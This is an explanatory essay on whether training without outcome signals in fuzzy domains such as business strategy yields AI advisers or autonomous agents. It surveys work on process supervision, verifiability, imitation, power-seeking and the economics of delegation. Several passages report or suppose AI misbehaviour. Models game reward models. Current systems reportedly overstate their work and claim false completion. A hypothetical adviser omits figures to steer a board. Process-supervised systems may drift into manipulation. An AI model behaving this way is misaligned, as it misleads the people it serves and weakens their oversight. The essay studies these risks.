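# Does the lack of outcome signals in fuzzy domains keep AI systems advisers rather than agents?

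## The claim, its terms and the steps it depends on

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training, which requires some way to tell better attempts from worse ones. In mathematics and programming, developers can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Strategy, policy, hiring and the choice of research directions have no comparable check. A company may wait five years to learn whether a strategy worked, and its managers may still disagree about it then. One view of AI development holds that models in such fields will therefore learn from imitation and from people's approval of their steps, and so will give advice while people continue to make the decisions. An opposing view holds that systems that act on their own will arrive regardless of the training signal, because customers want to hand this work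 over.

An *outcome signal* is information about whether a piece of work achieved its aim in the world, available soon enough to train on, so a developer training a model this year cannot use profits from 2031. A *fuzzy domain* is a field of work where outcome signals are scarce because people disagree about whether work succeeded, find out late or must spend heavily to check. The word "fuzzy" is common in alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, while for fuzzy tasks it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may differ. Most real jobs mix the two. A strategy paper, for example, includes crisp currency conversions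 and a fuzzy recommendation.

### One decision and the ways to train for it

A manufacturer might ask an AI system whether to enter a new market abroad. Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, used a similar example and sketched several ways to train an AI adviser for business decisions.

*Imitation training* teaches a model to reproduce what people, or other models, did in recorded examples. For the manufacturer's question, the examples would be past memos, such as consultants' reports, board papers and experienced staff's recommendations on similar questions. Nobody has to know how those ventures turned out, which makes the method convenient but also means that a model that copies the memos well will repeat their writers' mistakes. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an expert named Bob and asks whether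 a model that has imitated enough of Bob's output would keep working at Bob's level where nobody can check the results. He calls this a very open question, partly because Bob's output is limited and the data doesn't include his thoughts.

*Process-based training* uses judgements of a model's steps or proposals, made without looking at the results. Someone with experience of foreign expansion would read how the model estimated demand, which competitors it considered and what it proposed to do first, and would approve or reject each step. In Ought's version, this supervisor also has AI tools for examining a proposal thoroughly before anyone acts on it. People already trust much work on this basis. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had no earlier Webb telescopes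 to learn from. Ought says the hard part is breaking a long task into short pieces that each make sense alone, so that a person can judge them.

In *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a *grader* scores the final result of each, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader can be a test, a comparison with a known answer, a person, or a second model acting as judge. For the manufacturer's decision, a purely outcome-based score would be the profit or loss from the new market some years later. *Verifiability*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives three conditions for this kind of training. It must be possible to start afresh, to make many attempts, and to reward each attempt automatically. The manufacturer's decision fails all three, since the firm cannot undo its entry and try again, it makes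 few such moves in a decade, and no program can determine the reward. Karpathy thinks tasks like this depend on abilities carrying over from other training, or on "weaker means like imitation".

Developers can try to create the missing conditions in an *RL environment* (RL is short for reinforcement learning), a simulated workplace or program in which a model acts, with tasks and graders attached. A simulated company can enter a simulated market ten thousand times, but the model then learns how to succeed in the simulation, not necessarily in a real market. Or developers can settle for scoring the memo against a checklist, such as whether it estimates the size of the market, names the likely competitors and estimates the cost of withdrawing. A *rubric reward* is a training score computed from a list of weighted criteria like these, usually with a judge model doing the checking. Training on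 it counts as outcome-based reinforcement learning because the score is given to the finished product. But the score isn't an outcome signal, because a firm can lose money by following a memo that meets every criterion. Much of the dispute is about how far such a substitute can go.

Doubts about substitutes predate rubrics. One earlier substitute is the reward model, which learns to predict what human raters will like and then serves as a grader. In August 2024, Karpathy called reward models a proxy for what looks good to people, said that a language model quickly learns to game them, and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article (quoted in Willison, 2024).

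However the system is trained, the manufacturer could buy either of two different products. The advising version writes the memo and answers the directors' questions. It is *tool-like*, meaning that it produces advice or output on request and leaves the decision and the action to a person. The acting version gets a budget and a mandate. It commissions the market research, negotiates with distributors, sets the opening prices, changes them if sales are poor, and reports to the directors each quarter. Using it this way is *delegation*, which means handing over a whole task, including its intermediate decisions. Many arrangements lie in between, such as a system that negotiates freely but needs a person's signature on every contract.

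### Which kinds of fuzziness money can remove

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that how easily an AI system can be trained on a task depends on how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make training easier: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match real quality, and scores are fine enough to rank attempts. It matters which of these properties a task lacks, because developers can buy some of them but not others.

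Some work can be checked, but only with a lot of effort. Verifying the figures in the manufacturer's memo might take an analyst two weeks of telephone calls and reading customs law. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. He also explains that this obstacle can usually be overcome because people can do the slow part in advance. With an answer key, or a set of tests with good coverage, each later check takes almost no effort. A developer could pay specialists to research two hundred market-entry cases thoroughly, once, and then use their findings to check the facts in millions of attempts. Whether such work can be checked at scale therefore depends on budget, and developers of frontier models have large budgets.

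Some tasks of this sort may look uncheckable only because models are still bad at them. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking 12 models released over three years to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade.

Slow results are a separate problem, because more money can pay for many checks at once but can't shorten a five-year wait. Carlsmith gives the example "Did this business strategy make money?" The question has a quantitative answer, but he notes that training on it can take a lot of serial time and that the data points can be scarce. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population.

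The delay is a bigger problem when outcomes are scarce, because single results are noisy. Suppose that good advice raises the chance of a profitable venture from 50% to 60% (both figures are invented). It would take roughly 390 ventures under each adviser to tell the good one from the indifferent one at the usual levels of statistical confidence, and few firms ever attempt that many. Old cases help somewhat, since the result of a market entry in 2012 is already known. But the model may have been trained on text that reports the result, and the records never show what would have happened if the firm had not entered the market.

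When experts disagree about what counts as good, waiting for results does not necessarily help either. Two experienced directors can look at the same results and disagree about whether entering a market was wise, because one cares about market share and the other about cash. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this kind of disagreement among AI safety researchers who scored model-written research proposals. The researchers' estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%, compared with about 50% by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% on judgements they held with strong confidence. Dropping pairs of proposals scored less than two points apart on a five-point scale raised it to 77%, over a final set of 92 pairs.

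Money can buy part of that gain, since some disagreements arose only because one researcher had misread a proposal. Other disagreements were real differences about whether a technique would work, and the last improvement came from setting the close calls aside. A grader built on such labels could train a model to tell strong proposals from weak ones but give it little guidance on the close ones, where people presumably most want advice.

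Work beyond human judgement is the hardest to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well without being able to say how, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, from tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example of flawed judgement is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A board can similarly share a mistaken belief about foreign customers, and will then mark down a memo that contradicts it. Adding more reviewers who share the belief repeats the error, and may also do harm, because a model that learns from approval picks up the mistakes its reviewers fail to notice.

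Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining options when direct feedback fails. Developers can train on related tasks that are easier to judge and trust the ability to carry over, or they can strengthen the judges, for instance by splitting a question into parts that people can assess (the field calls this scalable oversight). Neither works well yet. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike reports that his team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. As fallbacks, he suggests having models imitate training examples that show good research taste, or using a carefully refined rubric as a grader in place of the missing outcome.

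### Two meanings of "agentic"

People call AI systems "agentic" in two senses, and the claim about advisers depends on both. *Operational autonomy* is how many steps a system takes without a person's approval. *Goal pursuit* is a model's own tendency to choose actions for their expected results and to persist when obstructed. Leike's essay describes the fear that models would "become agentic" and learn to pursue their own, unintended goals, which is the second sense. It also reports that Claude can carry out standard research workflows mostly autonomously, which is the first.

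A system can have much of one and little of the other. For example, a purchasing program might reorder stock, pay invoices and book freight day and night by fixed rules. Nobody approves its actions, but it stops if a supplier closes. By contrast, an adviser that can only write memos might learn to leave out the figures that make boards hesitate, if its training rewarded memos that boards accepted. It would then be steering the directors, even though they would still make every decision.

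A milder version of this already happens, according to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. It reports that, in its author's experience, current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, and that they often seem to "try" to make sloppy output look good. It is hard to tell from the behaviour alone whether the systems are pursuing a goal or only repeating a habit that some grader happened to reward. Either way, a system that only gives advice can still have this problem.

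### The four steps and the rival claim

Set out in order, the claim runs:

1. In fuzzy domains developers have no outcome signal.
2. They must therefore rely on imitation training and process-based training.
3. Models that learn in these ways develop little goal pursuit.
4. The products that developers build on them are therefore tool-like. They advise, and people decide and act.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Step 2 may not follow from step 1, because rubric rewards or simulations might substitute for the missing outcome signals. Step 3 may not follow from step 2, because no developer trains a model on market-entry memos alone. The same model has usually had a great deal of outcome-based reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, and persistence learned there might carry over into strategy even if good judgement does not. Step 4 switches from one meaning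 of "agentic" to the other, treating a model's weak goal pursuit as a reason for a product's low operational autonomy. The purchasing program shows that weak goal pursuit does not guarantee low autonomy.

The rival claim starts from what customers want. A manager who must approve every step saves little time, so she will prefer to delegate the whole task, and some vendor will sell her a system that takes it on, even if its model learned strategy entirely from old memos. Customers would then get autonomy without an outcome signal, which breaks step 4. Their money may also pay for new signals or passable substitutes, which would undermine steps 1 and 2. Carlsmith observes that the difficulty of evaluating work holds up the automation of many valuable tasks, and he expects strong economic incentives to overcome it. Both claims could be partly right, since firms might delegate whole tasks to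 systems that act constantly but do very little to pursue goals.

Different evidence bears on each step. Developers' spending on graders and simulated workplaces shows whether they can pay to get around step 1. Experiments that turn expert judgement into a training score test step 2, and experiments with imitation and step-by-step approval test step 3. For step 4, tests on professional work indicate whether a system could complete a whole task, while usage records and surveys of firms that deploy such systems show how much work people hand over in practice. Legal cases also matter here, since a hospital or bank may keep a person in charge because of liability rather than because of how the model was trained.

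## The argument that training without outcomes yields advisers

The four-step claim combines ideas that several people published between 2012 and 2025. Some of them were arguing for different conclusions. The oldest idea, that AI could remain a tool, had nothing to do with training.

### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the passage. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky thought much more intelligent software could work the same way. He contrasted this kind of tool with an "oracle", a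 system with its own aims that people restrict to answering questions.

Karnofsky's argument was about how people set software up. IBM's program Watson competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but Karnofsky pointed out that it could just as easily list its candidate answers with a score for each and let a person choose. He meant this as evidence that people can always use software as a tool. It also means that the same trained program can be an adviser or an agent, so IBM's training method did not determine which one Watson would be. The writer Gwern Branwen later replied that people would turn such tools into agents because agents are more useful.

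In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded job. A translation service, for example, would finish its document and stop. The whole collection could be very capable without any single system having a long-term goal. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, included Drexler's services among the designs that might do without goal-directed behaviour. But Ought noted that each service in Drexler's account learns from outcomes, and that only the division of labour between services follows a plan people can understand. Drexler's services are therefore tool-like even where outcome signals are plentiful, so the idea that missing outcome signals lead to tools needs a different basis.

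### Ought's case for supervising process

The closest source is Ought's 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. At the other end, training adjusts the whole system at once to improve its final results.

Ought's example of the outcome end of the spectrum is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at go, chess and shogi without studying human games. It has three networks. The first turns the position into an internal state, the second predicts how a move will change that state, and the third estimates how good a state is and which moves to consider. Training adjusts all three together towards whatever produces winning moves, so the internal states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, even though the second network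 looks like a model of the game that a person could inspect.

A literature review is the example at the other end. Someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements first makes the question precise and searches for papers. They then check whether each study was a randomised trial, had participants similar to them and has an acceptable risk of bias. They combine the studies that pass, or broaden the question if none do. A developer can collect demonstrations and feedback for each of these steps without learning whether the supplements worked.

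Ought's business adviser shows the same range. At the outcome end, a network like MuZero would learn from the resulting returns how to make trades, launch products and hire people. At the process end, the system would imitate actions that a supervisor approved beforehand. A mixed version would imitate people's choices but use a separate predictor of long-term results to choose between options that look about equally good. For the manufacturer considering a foreign market, a statistical model built from past ventures could rank several acceptable entry plans. So a developer who lacks outcome signals for the whole decision can still use some information about outcomes. Ought also concedes that neural networks always learn partly from outcomes, because training adjusts each internal part to whatever improves the whole network's performance.

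Ought's first reason for preferring process is usefulness. People want help with long-range forecasting, policy and institutional planning, but outcome data for such work is hard or impossible to gather. AI is much easier to train on tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or predicting what will happen in 30 minutes rather than 30 years. If developers could reliably break long tasks into short ones that people can judge, AI could help with the slow, important work too.

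The other reason is safety, since a system trained without an outcome measure has none to game. Any outcome a developer can measure is a proxy that will not fully separate what seems good from what is good. Ought expects a capable enough system to eventually raise its score by whatever means are easiest, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

This is a case for training AI on process where outcomes are unavailable, and Ought did not argue that the resulting systems would remain advisers. It imagined a future in which AI systems develop products, write code and run data centres, mostly with no person in the loop. In the good version of that future, the systems consist of components whose roles people could in principle understand. These systems would be trained on process and still operate with enormous autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim's last step,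 that training without outcomes yields advisers.

Ought also doubted that process-based training would win. It wrote that developers can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system for it, and that doing so destroys the separate meaning of the parts. Computer vision and language processing had both started with structured systems and then abandoned them for end-to-end training. In 2022 Ought thought either approach could still win, and it wrote the post to urge developers towards process. It feared that they would otherwise train powerful systems on flawed proxies, so it did not think that a lack of good outcome signals would force them to supervise process.

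### Verifier's law

Wei's 2025 post supports the first step more directly. His "verifier's law" links how easily AI can learn to produce a result to how easily that result can be checked. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size, the kind of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve works on by proposing and testing solutions. This problem has all five of his properties, while the manufacturer's decision has perhaps one.

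| Wei's property | Packing 11 hexagons | Entering a foreign market |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what is good | Smaller is better | Directors weigh cash and market share differently |
| A check takes seconds | A program measures the result | Results take years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | A firm makes few such moves |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes, size is the whole aim | Luck and exchange rates affect profit |
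| Scores can rank solutions | By size | By profit, once it is known |

Wei's explanation is that neural networks learn through many small corrections, and learn best when each correction carries a lot of information and the next one follows quickly. Karpathy described the same thing, in a post that Willison (2025) quoted, as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something.

A system can practise on the hexagons all day but can hardly practise the market entry at all, so step 1 looks sound, at least for the decision as a whole. But the law is about how easy training is, and it allows for training that is slow, expensive or indirect. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, but he does not predict that tasks which are hard to verify will remain unsolved.

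His evidence couldn't support that prediction anyway. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of those were easy to verify. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would have difficulty becoming popular. The record therefore shows how quickly AI masters work that is easy to check, but it includes very little hard-to-check work for comparison.

Wei also makes no claim about goal pursuit. The law concerns how readily a model gains a skill, not whether it persists when somebody gets in its way. A model could carry persistence over from training on code without carrying over good judgement. The difficulty of training a model in a domain therefore doesn't by itself show that the model won't pursue goals there.

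### Copying people who pursue goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument around the start of 2019. He argued that training an AI chief executive by reinforcement learning would take far too long, because the system would have to go through many complete stints in the job and receive a score for each. Shah concluded that developers would probably need a different method, and that the resulting system might not be goal-directed. He also held that imitation can produce a system that behaves like an agent without being goal-directed.

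Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that the person the system copies may well be pursuing a goal. In familiar situations the system can repeat what people did before, but to predict what a goal-directed person would do in a new one, it seemingly has to work out what would serve that person's goal. Dai argued that a goal-directed agent does the same sort of computation. A system that can't do this won't cope with new situations, and it does look more like a tool.

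In the manufacturer's case, suppose a model has learned from the records of managers who built sales networks abroad, and a distributor then defects to a competitor under a kind of contract that does not appear in those records. A model that imitated the managers well would look for another way to reach customers, while one that imitated them poorly would write a plausible letter and stop. On Dai's view, the second model is tool-like because it imitates poorly. This counts against step 3, because customers will pay for models that handle new situations, and those are the models most likely to have learned to reason towards goals.

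Shah answered that people are only partly goal-directed, so a faithful copy of a person would be too. He also thought that borrowed goals differ from a system's own. If his AI assistant switched aims whenever he did, it would be directed at whatever he wanted. He would not expect it to protect itself or gather resources as a system with a fixed aim of its own might.

A participant called ESRogs then asked what would cause the assistant to switch, since a network that had learned from someone pursuing the first aim and then stopped learning would presumably carry on with it. Shah agreed, and explained that he had been imagining a system that continued to learn from the person. A model trained on old memos and records can't do this, because the people it learned from are no longer around to change their minds. Its new owner would have to redirect it by instruction and hope that it complied.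 In a later comment Shah called imitation an unclear case, between systems that clearly pursue a goal and those that clearly don't.

The same discussion produced a better argument for Shah's side. Becoming more capable would make a person better at achieving their own aims, but it would only make an imitator better at resembling that person, limitations included. So imitation may copy goal pursuit, but it would not obviously increase it.

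The strongest reply to the objection is in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), which is about whether imitators could cause human extinction. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that an imitator able to simulate how people reason from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere, and that the ability might then work towards ends of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a routine must be given the goal, the available actions and their effects, and that it returns only a plan. It might plan to have computers made by sending emails and payments, but the computers won't be made unless something sends the emails and payments. The imitator runs the routine only to predict what a person would do, and making that prediction does not carry out the routine's own plans.

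Cohen and Hutter also distinguish ordinary human planning, which they call "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", from planning that uses every resource available. An imitator needs only ordinary planning to predict people. Since no human has ever gained total control over humanity, an imitator that did so would be imitating people very badly.

This is a good answer to the fear that an imitator will develop ambitions nobody showed it. It gives much less support to the idea that imitators are tool-like, because an agent product supplies the missing connection. If the manufacturer links the model to its email and bank accounts, the model's imitated actions will take effect. The model may then pursue the recorded managers' aims about as hard as they did, and would negotiate stubbornly if it faithfully copied a stubborn negotiator.

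Whether an imitator advises or acts would then depend largely on what people recorded. A model trained on consultants' memos will end with a recommendation, as the memos do, while one trained on managers' emails, orders and negotiations will send emails, place orders and negotiate. A developer can train both without outcome signals, and even Ought's process-based business adviser imitates *actions* that a supervisor approves.

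Arguments about pure imitators are also of limited use in practice, because today's leading language models are not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes them as reinforcement-learning agents that training holds close to a purely predictive base model. The base model is an imitator of sorts, but reassurance about it doesn't automatically carry over to the finished product.

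### What approval in advance removes, and what it costs

In process-based training, unlike imitation, a reviewer's judgement pushes the model towards some proposals and away from others. Karnofsky took up Ought's idea in 2022, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined Karnofsky's version in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). Byrnes imagines an AI working on cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks in isolation, prints out a proposed next step, and returns to thinking once the step is done. People occasionally pick a printout at random, study it carefully and decide how much they like it, and their verdict becomes the training signal.

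The private thinking could last five hours and be completely opaque. Ought's version is meant to limit such hidden work, but Karnofsky's version allows it as long as the system has no contact with the outside world while thinking. The key requirement is that training never passes credit or blame back through a period in which actions had real consequences.

Suppose the manufacturer's system drafts an email that flatters a foreign official, and the permit arrives early. Training on the eventual profit would make flattery more likely, even if nobody noticed it. If a reviewer scores the draft before anyone sends it, and nobody revises the score afterwards, the early permit has no effect on training. Likewise, the system cannot learn to seek money, influence or computing power from the fact that they proved useful. Byrnes accepts that the method solves this particular problem, provided the isolation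 is reasonably secure. Researchers have since tested the idea under the name MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

Other incentives remain, because reviewers make mistakes and training will therefore favour proposals that look better than they are. Byrnes expects the explanations that accompany proposals to become more elaborate, then gradually turn into manipulation and even disinformation wherever reviewers can't check them. He agrees with Karnofsky that this is much less dangerous than a system that manipulates people into helping it escape. It is still a serious defect for someone buying advice, because they act on those explanations.

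Byrnes also doubts that the method prevents long-term goals. A reviewer approves a step partly because of where it seems likely to lead, so the system needs expectations about the future to anticipate the verdict. A system that has acquired certain long-term goals may do well at every review because of them. As long as those goals lead it to propose steps that reviewers approve, training will strengthen the goals along with the good proposals. The goals and the approved steps might first conflict in some new situation, when it is too late to correct the system.

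He thinks a capable system would probably end up with some goals of this kind. This depends on his view that future AI will learn by a form of reinforcement learning similar to that in the human brain, and he warns that readers with other assumptions may reach other conclusions. He is less worried about a system trained almost entirely to imitate human text. He would expect it to plan only for goals that people typically have, using only methods that people typically use, which is close to Cohen and Hutter's position. But he strongly doubts that such training could produce AI powerful enough to transform the world.

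Training without outcomes also makes a system less capable. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it goes out, and that the boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right. This employee doesn't care whether the project succeeds, or even whether anyone replies. Real employees are never quite like this, since even lazy ones expect to deal with what happens later.

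In one example, an AI with this outlook is designing an aeroplane, and its most useful next step is to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. Training can favour that question only if a reviewer can recognise that it, out of a thousand or a million similar questions, moves the project forward. The reviewer needs to know metallurgy and everything that has happened in the design so far, and in the extreme case has to redo much of the project. Byrnes expects the same problem with steps taken to gather information, and with good moves made for reasons that people can't follow, such as moves by the go program AlphaGo that expert players said their teachers would have punished.

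In 2023 Byrnes thought this disadvantage might be zero for the AI of the time, which was not very good at figuring things out, but would become very large as systems improved. If he is right, the disadvantage is a more promising way to get from step 2 of the claim to step 4 than weak goal pursuit is. Training on advance approval makes a system good at writing proposals that convince a well-informed outsider, which is more or less what a board wants from an adviser. Running the foreign subsidiary for a year requires a feel for the project that outsiders lack, and many small enquiries whose value is hard to explain. The system might therefore be a better adviser than manager simply because it lacks a manager's skills.

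However, that would be a difference of degree. Reviewers with more time and better AI tools could approve more of the obscure but useful steps. Byrnes also measures the disadvantage against a competitor that trains however it likes, but in a fuzzy domain that competitor may also lack a good outcome signal, and a firm might accept a mediocre automated manager if nobody sells a better one.

### Which steps argument can settle

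Reasoning alone is enough to establish step 1 for whole decisions like the manufacturer's, but only measurement will show how much of each job consists of parts that somebody can check. Reasoning does not establish the "must" in step 2, because Ought's mixed adviser already avoids it in theory. Developers will have to test whether such substitutes teach good judgement.

Part of step 3 follows from logic. If no score depends on consequences, training cannot favour an action because of its consequences. But whether the trained model pursues goals has to be tested. An experiment could train one model on advisers' memos and another on managers' recorded actions, give each control of the same simulated project, and then block the obvious way forward. If the model trained on memos also looked for another way, imitating advisers would be a weak safeguard. Adding a third model with earlier outcome-based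 training on code would test whether persistence learned from code carries over.

Step 4 fails as a matter of logic, as the example of the purchasing program showed. It could still be roughly true in practice if models manage whole projects badly in fields where they had no outcome-based training, or if customers prefer to keep the decisions.

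## The argument that demand for delegation brings autonomy anyway

Gwern Branwen doubts that customers will keep making the decisions for long. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* answers Karnofsky's case for tool AIs by arguing that having a person approve each action costs too much, and that systems which choose their own actions also become more intelligent. Only the argument about cost works without an outcome signal.

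### The price of a person's approval

Suppose an AI system at the manufacturer's foreign subsidiary takes two minutes to prepare a decision about a discount, and a manager takes eight minutes to read and approve it (invented figures). Making the system twice as fast would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, while dropping the approval would cut it to two. Branwen explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. In his example of high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast.

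A firm therefore gains more from removing the person as the system improves. Branwen thinks this gain could justify using a system that is worse than the person in many respects but much cheaper or faster. The time saved doesn't depend on how the system learned the job, so the argument applies equally to fuzzy domains. It is a direct objection to step 4 of the claim.

Approval can also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later the players picked from moves that the program suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, the humans' mistakes, even clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won. Because every game ends in a result, chess players could discover that the human had become the weaker partner. But a board might keep a director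 who makes its AI system's plans worse, or remove one who makes them better, and not find out for years.

Sometimes a person still oversees the system but no longer really decides what it does. Branwen compares such overseers to drivers who lose their sense of direction by following satellite navigation, and he reports signs that work pressure was leading the people in charge of US military drones to approve decisions without really reviewing them. Such a system still formally has low operational autonomy, so counts of approvals can understate how much decision-making people have handed over.

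Branwen concludes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". He writes that people want to be at their destination, not to have good directions. He accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow adoption, but he expects buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". That exception is important in fuzzy domains, where agents may well be considerably worse and buyers may have trouble telling.

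### Learning by acting

Branwen's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are more informative than others. A fixed medical trial might give every treatment the same number of patients, but an adaptive trial can stop early or move patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate. Branwen notes that adaptive designs can gain 50% or more over equal allocation. The manufacturer's agent could likewise place small orders in four cities and send the next shipment where it would learn most, while an adviser would have to ask somebody to run the trial.

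He also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where actions help, and fuzzy domains lack that data. An agent might learn within weeks from sales in four cities where to send the next shipment, but not whether the firm should have gone abroad at all.

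Some of the choices on Branwen's list are internal to the system, such as which parts of a document to focus on or how long to compute before answering. A model could learn to make those choices well on problems with known answers, then apply what it learned to strategy. Training would still require outcome signals, but they could come from a field other than strategy.

### Useful, convenient or accidental

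Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) separates the reasons developers might build agents. The paper is concerned with systems that use a model of the world to choose actions in pursuit of objectives, and that understand power well enough to plan with it. This is close to goal pursuit, and it doesn't require a system to act alone. A system that only answers questions can qualify if it plans its answers to promote an objective, but writing an excellent business plan for some other reason isn't enough.

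Carlsmith expects pressure towards such systems because planning is useful, the available techniques may produce it, and it may arise as a by-product. He compares the last two sources of pressure to the market for wooden tables. Buyers may not want flammable tables, but if wood is the cheapest material and wood burns, manufacturers still have an incentive to make tables that burn.

He considers usefulness the strongest reason. Planning helps most in complex, unfamiliar settings that allow little trial and error, and his examples include selling profitable products and achieving political goals. The manufacturer's market entry fits this description closely. Planning would therefore be especially valuable in fuzzy domains, where developers also have few ways to train it directly.

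Carlsmith is cautious about how much planning such work needs. He thinks people have often been wrong to argue that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it. For instance, the self-driving cars of 2022 had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though driving might have seemed to require it.

He also describes how several modest systems could together replace a chief executive. One would predict a plan's effect on long-term earnings, and another would generate plans that score well on that prediction. A third would predict whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and others would carry out the pieces. No single system need have the goal of raising earnings, but together they would plan to raise them. A person could fill one of the roles, though Carlsmith expects pressure to automate it as the rest speeds up. Missing outcome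 signals would affect the earnings predictor more than the legal and ethical check, because developers could train the check on recorded judgements but would need data on how past strategies turned out to train the predictor.

The reason based on techniques could favour either advisers or agents in a fuzzy domain. If a developer built a separate model for strategy, the easiest training methods would be imitation and approval. These would favour an adviser, if step 3 is right. But Carlsmith suggests that where training data are scarce, it may be best to train a general planner elsewhere, for example in simulated worlds with other agents, and then adapt it to each task. The shortage of data about strategy would then be a reason to start with an agent. Training on code and mathematics already plays a similar part in today's leading models.

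Planning that arises as a by-product of training is harder to predict. A system trained only to predict text could develop internal planning that its designers did not intend and perhaps could not detect. Carlsmith thinks this is more likely the more planning helps with the prediction. Branwen makes the related observation that GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

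### An economic model of unchecked work

Neither Branwen nor Carlsmith puts a price on checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper, build a model around it. Every task in the model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

- cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ effective computing power
- cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience of the person checking

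Firms can automate a task profitably when the cost to automate is below the human wage, and they can afford to check the work when the cost to verify is below their budget for checking. The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost, even if the checking takes only an afternoon, because the person who signed off remains responsible until the result is known. Experience reduces this cost because an expert can sometimes foresee the result.

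Computing power can grow much faster than human experience. In the simplified version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, until it covers all of them. Suppose that share is 30% and people can afford to check 40% of tasks (invented figures). After one doubling, agents can do 60% cheaply while people can still check only 40%, so at least 20% of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone" and expect firms to automate them anyway. They call the difference between the two shares the measurability gap.

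They expect this because each firm compares the price of checking with the losses it will bear itself. It spends more on checking until another dollar would save only a dollar of liability. If nobody makes the firm pay for failures, it spends the minimum.

Delegation can save money even without good checks. In a made-up example, a manufacturer has to settle 1,000 small contracts with foreign shops each year, and each serious mistake costs it $2,000. Checking the AI system's work properly costs $300 a contract, because an expert has to redo much of it.

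| Who settles the contract | Cost of work and checks | Serious mistakes | Expected loss to firm | Total per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $400 | 5% | $100 | $500 |
| AI system with expert check | $310 | 4% | $80 | $390 |
| AI system without a real check | $10 | 12% | $240 | $250 |

The unchecked system makes more than twice as many mistakes as the employee and still costs half as much. It would remain cheaper than the employee until about one contract in four went wrong. Suppose each mistake also costs the shops $3,000, which the manufacturer never repays. When everyone's losses are counted, the employee costs $650 per contract, the checked system $510 and the unchecked system $610. The checked system is then cheapest overall, but the manufacturer has no reason to pay for checking unless a court or an insurer makes the manufacturer bear the shops' losses.

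The same reasoning favours having a person review the market entry decision itself. If a wrong decision would cost $20 million, a review that reduces the chance of one by a percentage point is worth $200,000. The firm might therefore delegate the thousand contracts but ask only for advice on going abroad, because more is at stake, even if both are equally hard to check.

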